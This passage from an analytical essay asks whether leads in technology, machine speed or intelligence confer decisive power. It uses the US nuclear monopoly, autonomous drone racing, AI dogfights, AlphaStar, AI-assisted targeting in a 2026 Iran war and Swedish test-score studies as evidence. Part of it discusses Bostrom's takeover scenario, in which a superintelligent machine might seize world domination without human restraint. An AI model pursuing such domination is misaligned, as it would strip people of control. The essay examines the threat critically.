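Some of the best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first doubted the news, then wrongly argued that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He presented a much better calculation eight days later. This is hard to reconcile with Powers's view, because someone who had been hiding the right answer for years should not have needed a week to find it.

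But Rose's explanation is not enough either. A German army report of February 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kg, a range that includes the modern value. Officials had a better figure than Frisch and Peierls, but still chose not to build the factories. Walker's account fits this evidence best. The choice was also reasonable, because Germany was short of labour and under air attack, and Allied bombers would have tried to destroy anything like Oak Ridge.

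The two sides also differed in how much they feared an enemy bomb. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to start at once because Germany might already be working on a bomb, to which "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". German leaders had no comparable fear of an Allied bomb.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Bostrom uses this period to illustrate what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the leader may also need to be safe from any attack others could make, now or later.

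Bostrom thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises his argument, describes two ways the country could have used the advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to attack any rival that tried to make a bomb. Von Neumann favoured a preventive attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too at times. Alternatively, the United States could have offered to give up its monopoly in return for a strong world authority. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and no country could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because America's allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

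The military option was weaker than it looks, because for most of the period there were very few bombs. The US government has since published the size of its stockpile:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The bombs were also hard to use. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the bombs of 1948 weighed about five tons each and took 39 men more than two days to assemble, and only about 30 American bombers could carry them. Commenters on the online essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* add that new jet fighters could have shot down many of these slow aircraft, and that the Americans did not know where much of the Soviet nuclear programme was. These problems cast doubt on Dialogue Review's claim that a first strike would have destroyed Soviet capacity to develop a bomb.

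In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%. By comparison, the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

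American leaders also had little wish to use the bomb again. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* describes President Harry Truman as convinced that it was only for rare moments of extreme danger, and says no clear strategy for using it had emerged. Other countries acted as if the United States was unlikely to use it. In 1948 the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted nearly a year, although only the United States had atomic bombs.

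Bostrom attributes American restraint to the enormous human and moral toll of an attack, and to governments' reluctance to gamble everything. He argues that a superintelligent machine might not share this reluctance, and that a large enough technological lead would greatly reduce the toll. These are fair points about a hypothetical future, but judging by the figures for the 1940s, the United States could have done terrible damage and probably could not have dominated the world. Its numerical lead was greater after its monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, but by then an American attack risked an atomic reply against allied cities in Europe.

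### How the Soviet Union caught up

The American monopoly on the bomb ended much sooner than many Americans expected. The American Spectator's *No Monopoly on Mass Destruction* reports that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years to build one, because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's uranium. Project scientists expected it to take much less time. The mistake mattered because the United States was relying on the bomb to balance a Soviet army that it could not match in tanks, as the Jackson Free Press notes in a review of Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*.

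In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists first saw the report. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports in the safes of the security police.

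Efforts to keep the project secret sometimes revealed information about it. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second version. Soviet readers compared the versions line by line and realised that the problem was important. The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it. Stalin then greatly expanded the Soviet project.

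Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb on their own. They had worked out for themselves that a bomb needed fast neutrons, something the Americans had learned from the British.

Spies could pass on the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories to make one. It gave the project top priority after August 1945 and soon had a detailed description of a working bomb, yet it took four years to produce its own. The Americans had taken three years from the time they made their project a priority, without knowing whether a bomb would work. The Soviets were so short of uranium that, according to the head of their programme, the uranium they seized in Germany brought their first reactor forward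 by about a year. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952.

### When an idea is enough

Fission made it possible to build a powerful bomb from a small amount of metal, but it helped only a country that could afford the factories and whose leaders would risk building them. Germany had a usable estimate, but its leaders did not take that risk. In 1941 the Soviet Union gave its nuclear work a much lower priority because it was fighting off an invasion.

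The country that gets there first must also produce enough of the new weapon before its rivals can copy it:

time to build enough < time for rivals to copy

The size of the advantage needed to win depends on the opponent. Two bombs helped to end the war with Japan, which was already close to defeat, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet attack contributed. Against the Soviet Union, 170 bombs were probably too few, and by the time the United States had more, rivals had copied the weapon. Cortés's ships were a far smaller invention, but they helped to win a siege that lasted less than three months, too short for the Mexica to build a fleet of their own.

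A secret can last much longer when rivals do not know how to start. China kept silk-making largely to itself for over two thousand years. Research on fission, by contrast, appeared in scientific journals from 1939, so any country with good physicists could start there. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partial version nine months later and a full one in 1955.

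## Machine speed in drone races, dogfights and air strikes

A fighter pilot may have only a second or two to respond to an opponent's turn, while countries in an arms race have months or years to respond to a new weapon. That leaves the pilot little time to think of anything clever. If speed can ever beat better judgement, it should do so in contests this short. Machines now compete with people in several such contests, and they react much faster than any human.

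### Boyd's cycle

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the American fighter pilot and military theorist John Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. This cycle is often called the OODA loop.

Boyd developed the idea partly from the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15, a jet that climbed faster and flew higher. He thought the F-86 pilots did well because they could see more from their cockpits and switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly. Many of them were also better trained than their opponents, so the war's record cannot show how much the quick switching contributed.

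Suppose one pilot completes a cycle in two seconds and the other in three. By the time the slower pilot acts on what he saw, the faster one has already changed course, and the slower pilot's move answers a situation that no longer exists. The size of the error depends on how sharply the opponent turns. If a pilot assumes that the opponent will fly straight on, but the opponent accelerates sideways at a, then after a delay of t the opponent is

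½at²

away from the expected place. In a 6g turn, a is about 59 metres per second squared. A delay of 0.2 seconds gives an error of about 1.2 metres, less than the width of a fighter. A delay of one second gives 29 metres, enough to miss completely. Because the delay is squared, halving it cuts the error to a quarter.

A pilot who correctly predicts the turn avoids this error, however slow his reactions. Prediction can therefore substitute for speed, and Boyd's later work allowed for this. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the blog Slightly East of New by someone who worked with him, Boyd still described a simple sequence of four steps in 1989 and drew a fuller diagram only in the 1990s. In that diagram, orientation depends on experience, culture and analysis as well as new information. It can also guide action directly, without a separate decision, so an experienced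 pilot is fast partly because he recognises what he is looking at.

### How a drone flies a race by itself

Drone racers fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from a camera on board. An autonomous drone has to fly itself using onboard computers. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology describe how they built one with a single camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

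The camera takes 90 pictures a second. Software predicts where the next gates should appear and crops the picture to that area, and a neural network marks which pixels belong to a gate. Since the gates have a known size and shape, the software can calculate the drone's position from where their corners appear in the picture. It combines this estimate with the inertial measurements, giving less weight to whichever source is more uncertain at that moment.

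A second, very small neural network then turns the estimated position and motion into commands for the four motors, 500 times a second. It learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers randomly varied the simulated drone's properties so the network would still work on a real drone that behaved a little differently.

At its top speed of 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), the drone travels less than 6 cm between motor commands. In 0.2 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time, it travels 5.6 metres, and the gate openings are only 1.5 metres wide. Human pilots can fly at such speeds because they know the track and steer according to where the drone is about to be.

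### Swift and the races in Abu Dhabi

An autonomous drone first beat champion pilots in 2022. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* the following year that their system, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three champions on an indoor track. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time. The races were on the researchers' own track, and Swift had trained with help from a motion-capture system in the building.

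The Delft team's system, MonoRace, had neither advantage when it raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers designed the drones and the track and banned external tracking. MonoRace won a knockout tournament between the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots. The table gives official times in seconds for seven of its eight races. A dash means the results list no time, presumably because the drone did not finish.

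| Race | Autonomous drone | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | MonoRace 17.18 | Vicent – |
| Quarter-final | KAIST – | Killian 24.07 |
| Quarter-final | Fly for Future – | Yuki 23.06 |
| Semi-final | MonoRace 16.59 | Killian – |
| Semi-final | Platonair – | Yuki 20.74 |
| Runner-up race | Platonair 19.14 | Killian 19.71 |
| Final | MonoRace – | Yuki – |

MonoRace beat the fastest human time on the list by about three seconds. But only one of these seven races has times for both drones, so reliability decided most of them. The human pilots' slower times may also understate their ability, because a pilot whose opponent has crashed has no reason to take risks.

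But at the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Kim knew the course by heart and waited until the machine made a mistake. TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. Kim's win is more recent than the Delft victory of 2025, which was the subject of news coverage in October 2026 such as DeGeurin's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026).

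### Reactions, control and planning

Swift took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what its sensors detected, while expert pilots took about 220. It took off 0.12 seconds earlier than they did on average, which is about a quarter of the half-second gap between its best time and the best human time. Quick reactions also helped it correct errors in flight, so they probably contributed more than that to its lead.

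The rest of Swift's advantage came from flying a better course more exactly. It kept its motors closer to their limits and made tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesised that Swift was optimising over a longer stretch of track than human pilots, who seem to plan about one gate ahead. If so, part of its advantage was planning.

The Delft team's results separate these factors better because the team trained several control networks for the same drone. All of them issued 500 commands a second, but their course times ranged from about 16 to 23 seconds, so reaction speed cannot explain the gap. The networks were trained to balance speed and safety differently, and the slowest was the most reliable, completing 38 of its 43 flights.

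Rival teams' results support the same conclusion. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that reached 43 km/h in the main time trial in Abu Dhabi, less than half of MonoRace's top speed on the same kind of drone. Both systems could react faster than a person, but only MonoRace had learned to take advantage of its faster reactions.

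Prediction also compensated for bad sensor data. In hard turns the drone's accelerometer exceeded its range and gave wildly wrong readings, which caused several crashes. The team then had the software replace those readings with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. A drone flown by one network had crashed in two of four flights without this correction, and it completed all three flights with it. These are very few flights, but the recorded data clearly showed the cause of the crashes.

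MonoRace could not detect other drones. This did not matter against human pilots, but in a race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace took off first, caught up with slower drones, flew into one and finished third. MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the Delft team had won the multi-drone title by January 2026, so the team had evidently solved at least part of this problem.

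### Dogfights

In August 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights.

Besides fast reactions, Heron's program had a very large perceptual advantage. The simulator gave it the exact position and speed of the opposing aircraft at every moment, while Banger had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Pilots often lose dogfights because they lose sight of the enemy.

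The rules also helped Heron's program. The aircraft had only guns, and the simulator counted damage whenever the target was in a narrow cone ahead of the attacker's nose, between about 500 and 3,000 feet away. Heron's program often flew straight at Banger and fired very accurately as the two aircraft approached each other. Air forces forbid such head-on gun attacks in training because the aircraft might collide, so Banger had spent his career learning not to make them. He lasted longer in the fifth fight after changing his tactics, which suggests he might have improved with more practice against the program.

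Tests in real aircraft removed some of these artificial conditions. Between December 2022 and September 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. DARPA has not said who won, so the tests are evidence that software can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but not that it fights better than a person.

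Most modern air combat takes place at longer range, where missiles and radar matter more than turning quickly. In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing tested software in a Swedish Gripen E fighter, including in mock fights against another Gripen beyond visual range. The software controlled the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire. That December, an uncrewed Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat working with crewed aircraft destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. This tested the weapon and the teamwork, but it did not test judgement against an opponent because the target drone did not fight back.

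### How researchers limited AlphaStar's speed

The dispute over AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, led to one of the more careful attempts to separate the effects of speed and strategy. Players build an economy and an army while fighting in real time. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by ten games to none.

DeepMind said that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than MaNa's 390. Critics, including the blogger Aleksi Pietikäinen, replied that the averages were misleading. People make many unnecessary clicks to keep their hands moving, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had an effect. Its rate also rose sharply in battles. DeepMind's limit allowed up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. AlphaStar used such bursts to control soldiers in several places at once,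 pulling each out of danger just before it would have died. It could also see everything within sight of its units at once, whereas people have to move the camera.

MaNa won the eleventh game, played live, against a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera. He repeatedly landed a few soldiers near AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar quickly turned its whole army round to deal with them, and it never found a better response. But this version had trained for only a week, so the camera was probably not its only handicap.

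For a paper in *Nature* later that year, DeepMind kept the camera restriction and, after consulting professional players, limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European servers. The cap removed much of its speed advantage, so the result depended more on its intelligence, although AlphaStar still had the advantage of never misclicking. The result shows that a machine could play at a very high level without superhuman bursts of actions, but not how many of the ten wins against TLO and MaNa depended on them.

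### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines data from many sources, identifies high-priority targets and helps choose weapons for them. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

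That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The site was struck three times. Just Security reports that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit.

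Press reports agree that the Americans were using old information, which listed the building as part of a naval base although it had since become a school. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that the analyst's note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and information about the school was public.

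The reports differ on AI's role. Semafor's sources blame people working from outdated information. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) describes AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude recommended the school as a target, what the officers saw on their screens, or how long anyone spent checking. Even the military may struggle to find this out. Airwars, which investigates civilian casualties, reports that a spokesperson could not tell whether particular American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024 had relied on machine learning.

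### Did speed cause the mistake?

The American military failed to correct its records between 2019 and 2026, and the pace of the first day can't explain that failure. It has also made similar mistakes without such software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

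But haste may be why nobody caught the error in time. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting system contained repeated warnings to recheck old information, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

A simple calculation shows how speed can multiply errors. Let N be the number of targets, p the share with wrong information and d the share of those errors that checking catches. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

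N × p × (1 − d)

As a made-up example, suppose that 1% of proposed targets are wrong. If planners review 100 targets and catch 80% of the errors, they should expect 0.2 mistaken strikes. If they review 1,000 and have time to catch only 20%, they should expect eight, or forty times as many mistakes from ten times as many targets. If a slower campaign would eventually have covered the same 1,000 targets, the extra mistakes would come only from the weaker checking.

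Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, says that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military work can speed up that kind of error. He adds that militaries rarely ask for software features that prevent civilian harm. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). There is little sign so far that AI by itself makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

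The pace of the strikes did not win the war either. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven could help them hit targets sooner, but it was not built to answer the strategic question of which targets would make Iran give in.

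### When to stop and check

Let L be the harm from acting on wrong information and C the cost of the delay. Stopping to check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > C

A drone gains little from deliberating during a race, because the gates are in known positions, the goal is a fast finish, and the worst likely outcome is a broken drone. A pause of even a fifth of a second would send it into a gate. Speed wins under these conditions, provided that someone has already trained the controller. An engineer can spend weeks on that training without slowing the drone in the race.

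The calculation is harder when the danger is both real and uncertain. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had only a few minutes to decide and believed that an attacking fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's systems had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. If the crew had been right, waiting could have killed them, so both C and L were high.

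The delay would have mattered much less at Minab, because a building cannot move away. The planners could have rechecked the fixed sites on their list before the war began, without slowing the first day's strikes.

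## Test scores of soldiers, earners and leaders

Everyone who enlists in the American armed forces takes an aptitude test, and for decades Sweden tested nearly all its young men. These records let researchers test whether the most intelligent people are the most successful within a society, where everyone has roughly the same laws, tools and stored knowledge. The differences in intelligence are far smaller than those between a hunter and a mammoth, but the military measured them before anyone knew who would succeed, so researchers don't have to infer intelligence from success.

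### What the tests measure

The American military's test has separate parts on subjects such as vocabulary, arithmetic and mechanics. The military combines some of them into a single score, the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. The tests measure how well people reason and learn from text, but they barely measure long-term planning and don't measure how well people deal with others. Schooling also raises scores.

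To compare scores on different scales, researchers use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On the IQ scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average (85 to 115), and about one in 44 scores more than two standard deviations above it (over 130).

A correlation, r, measures how closely two measurements go together. It ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect match), or to −1 if one falls as the other rises. If test scores and income have a correlation of 0.3, people who score two standard deviations above average on the test should, on average, have incomes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The square of the correlation, here 0.09, is the share of the variation in income that test scores account for.

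The American military sorts recruits into categories by AFQT score. Warne (2026), in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, gives rough IQ equivalents:

| Category | AFQT percentile | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| I | 93–99 | 122 or more |
| II | 65–92 | 106–121 |
| IIIA | 50–64 | 100–105 |
| IIIB | 31–49 | 93–99 |
| IV | 10–30 | 81–92 |
| V | 1–9 | 80 or less |

### Tank crews

Graham (1989), in *Assessing the Impact of Mental Category on Simulated Tank Gunnery Performance*, tested 547 trainees on a simulator with almost the same controls as an M1 tank. Software acted as the tank commander, finding every target and giving perfect orders, so the results depended on the gunner alone. Soldiers in the higher mental categories, I and II, hit 14% more targets than those in category IV and fired two seconds sooner. Combining speed and accuracy, Graham estimated that category IV gunners performed at 73% of the higher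 group's level.

The advantage of higher intelligence can therefore be measured in tanks. To match the hits per minute of 100 tanks with high-scoring gunners, an army would need about 137 tanks with low-scoring gunners (100/0.73). If the two forces fought each other under Lanchester's square law, about 117 would be enough for an even fight, because 0.73 × 117² ≈ 100².

Graham, Leet and colleagues (1989) then tested whole crews in *Soldier Performance Research Project*. They paired 120 tank commanders with 120 drivers in every combination of ability, and the researchers provided the gunners and loaders. Each crew prepared a tank and drove it along a 15-kilometre course with mock ambushes. The exercise simulated the loader's death, using artificial blood, and later the deaths of the commander and gunner, which left the driver to get the tank out of danger and report its position.

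Crews with category IV commanders performed at 67% of the level of crews whose commanders were in categories I and II. Crews with category IIIA commanders performed about as well as those in the top two categories, so scores well above average brought little extra benefit. The commander's and driver's scores together explained 19% of the variation in performance between crews, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. Adding a test of job knowledge raised the share explained to 30%.

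The evidence from live firing is less consistent. In 1984 researchers at the West Point military academy analysed the scores of 1,131 crews in Germany and estimated that category I commanders and gunners did about 20% better than category IV pairs in the M1 and 75% better in the older M60. They thought the M1's more advanced fire controls made up for weaker crews. But Graham's simulator test found about the same gap between high and low scorers whether or not the fire controls were fully working. Later analyses of live firing in Germany found little or no relationship with test scores.

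Graham and colleagues argue that mental tests failed to predict gunnery scores because the gunnery scores were unreliable. Crews that shot well by day were no more likely than others to shoot well by night, and crews could repeat a stage they had failed. This explanation is convincing, but it leaves simulators and exercises, in which nobody was in danger, as the main evidence.

### Ability, experience and training

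Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, studied soldiers who operate Patriot missiles, which shoot down aircraft. A 2005 review by the research organisation RAND gives their results from simulated air battles:

| Result | Category I | Category IIIA | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 48 | 42 |
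| Hits on the sites they were defending, out of 28 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Missiles used for ten tactically correct kills | 20 | 22 | 24 |

Moving up one category improved results at least as much as an extra year of experience or frequent training.

The RAND review also describes a study of three-person signals teams, who had to get a communications system working within a time limit. The researchers tested teams straight out of training and teams from serving units, then estimated each kind of team's chance of success:

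| Team's average category | Newly trained | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| I | 76% | 89% |
| II | 60% | 80% |
| IIIA | 40% | 63% |
| IIIB | 25% | 47% |
| IV | 13% | 29% |

Newly trained teams did almost as well as serving teams whose test scores were one category lower. In this task, experience in a unit therefore made about as much difference as one category of test scores.

Practice can have a much larger effect over a whole career. In another study that RAND reviews, pilots flew mock air battles. Those with 500 career flying hours had a 35% chance of shooting down the opponent and a 14% chance of losing their own aircraft. With 4,000 hours, the chances were 49% and 3%. Some of this difference may be because better pilots stay in the job longer.

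Most of this research describes the armed forces of the 1980s. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek write in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that researchers still know little about which personal attributes make people perform better in the military.

### Project 100,000

In October 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, lowered the minimum test score for military service. He believed that the tests underrated young men from poor families and that military training would help them in civilian life. In just over five years the programme, Project 100,000, admitted 341,127 men with a median IQ of 83. About nine-tenths of them entered under the lower mental standards and the rest under lower physical ones.

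Warne reports that 94.6% of Project 100,000 recruits passed basic training, against 97.5% of a comparison group. The recruits were about twice as likely to face a court martial (3.0% against 1.4%) and about half as likely to reach the rank of E-5, equivalent to an army sergeant, within two years (14% against 29%). The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) reports that Army supervisors rated more than 90% of the recruits excellent in conduct and efficiency.

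Such ratings hide differences that objective tests reveal. The Army tested tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks on their job tasks. In all four jobs, category IV men did worse than higher scorers just after training. The category IV repairmen and supply specialists never caught up. The tank crewmen and cooks could, but it took at least five years, and men in the project normally served no more than two.

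The Navy tried to train 30 of the men to repair airframes and gave them extra teaching. Six of them (20%) failed the final course, compared with the usual 1.2%. The group lagged far behind on some tests of job knowledge but much less so on practical tasks such as metalworking. Low scores seem to matter less in work that people can learn by repetition.

The men also had less schooling, which makes it hard to separate the effects of education and intelligence. Only 43% had finished high school, compared with 76% of the recruits in the control group.

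Sources disagree about their death rate. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center says that men who joined the Marines under the project in 1968 were two and a half times as likely to die in combat as Marines with higher scores. Warne, who considers the question unresolved, cites a study of Marines who joined around that time, in which 4.8% of the project's men and 4.2% of the others died, a difference that could be due to chance.

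### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Swedish men took their tests at about 18, when they reported for compulsory military service. The military also measured their height, and psychologists interviewed them to rate what economists call noncognitive ability, which includes qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Since nearly every man took part, researchers can compare leaders with the whole male population.

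Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used these records to study the country's politicians. The cognitive scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. The table gives some of the study's averages for men, which Barak and Edelman reproduce in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
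|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Swedish politicians score above average on intelligence tests, but lower than the country's doctors. About a quarter of Swedish men score higher than the average parliamentarian. Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians still scored above average after allowing for family background, so the result is not only due to clever, well-connected families producing politicians.

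A modest difference in averages can still mean a large difference in a man's chances. Suppose that parliamentarians' scores have the same bell-shaped spread as everyone else's, but with an average 0.7 standard deviations higher. A man who scores z standard deviations above average is then

e^(0.7z)

times as likely to be in parliament as a man with an average score. For a man two standard deviations above average, this comes to about four. He is also about 16 times as likely to be there as a man two standard deviations below average.

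*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height combined. But that top 5% would include 65,000 of the men studied, far more than there are large companies to run. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability.

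The pay of large companies' chief executives was much more exceptional than their abilities. According to a 2014 version of the study by Adams and colleagues, they were in the top 0.2% for pay, and the three traits explained less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and the population's.

In a 2023 study of about 59,000 Swedish men, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol found a similar mismatch among high earners in general. Average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The researchers think that family background and early successes that lead to further ones matter more at the top. The most intelligent men may also tend to choose professions such as medicine or research, where salaries seldom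 reach the highest levels.

### Is power more closely linked to height?

In the May 2026 essay that used Stalin as a counterexample, Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because the American government gives the president authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning, and adds that extreme power may correlate even more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height.

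A correlation is a poor way to test this, because it is tiny for any position that very few people hold. If a share p of the population holds a position, and those people are on average d standard deviations above everyone else in some trait, the correlation is

r = d × √(p(1 − p))

Sweden has roughly 200 male parliamentarians among some four million men, a proportion of 0.00005. If their average test score is 0.7 standard deviations above that of other men, the correlation between score and being in parliament is only 0.005, even though men with high scores are much more likely to be in parliament. The correlation with height would also be tiny.

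Intelligence and height correlate about equally with more ordinary kinds of leadership. Two 2004 reviews led by the psychologist Timothy Judge found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, and 0.24 between height and becoming a leader. Gert Stulp and colleagues found in 2013 that American presidents had been much taller than other men of their generation. Taller candidates also received more votes than their opponents, but they were not significantly more likely to win. There are no comparable test scores for presidents, so Patel's suggestion about extreme power remains untested.

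The advantage of being tall is only partly physical, because good nutrition and health in childhood help both the body and the brain. In a 2014 study of 450,000 Swedish men, Petter Lundborg, Paul Nystedt and Dan-Olof Rooth found that cognitive ability, noncognitive ability, family background and muscular strength all helped explain why taller men earned more. The remaining difference came mainly from the low earnings of very short men.

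Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power within a society. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a useful advantage but not enough to give them control of a country. Grace adds that writers, actors and comedians often become famous by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich.

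Grace also points out that Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. This is weak evidence because Mensa's members have no common goal and mostly join for company. A better test would compare organisations with the same aim and similar resources but members of different ability.

### Reasons the effect might look small

People differ from one another much less than they differ from other animals, so comparisons within a society may miss what a very large lead in intelligence could do. Grace replies that human performance varies a great deal. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points. But chess players also differ enormously in how much they have practised, so this range is weak evidence about differences in intelligence.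 The tank tests are better evidence that ordinary differences between people can matter, though they cannot show the effect of a lead much larger than any between two people.

Selection can also hide the effect of intelligence. When an employer or university admits only people with high scores, those people differ less from one another, and the correlation between scores and success falls. If r is the correlation in the whole population and selection reduces the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

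ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

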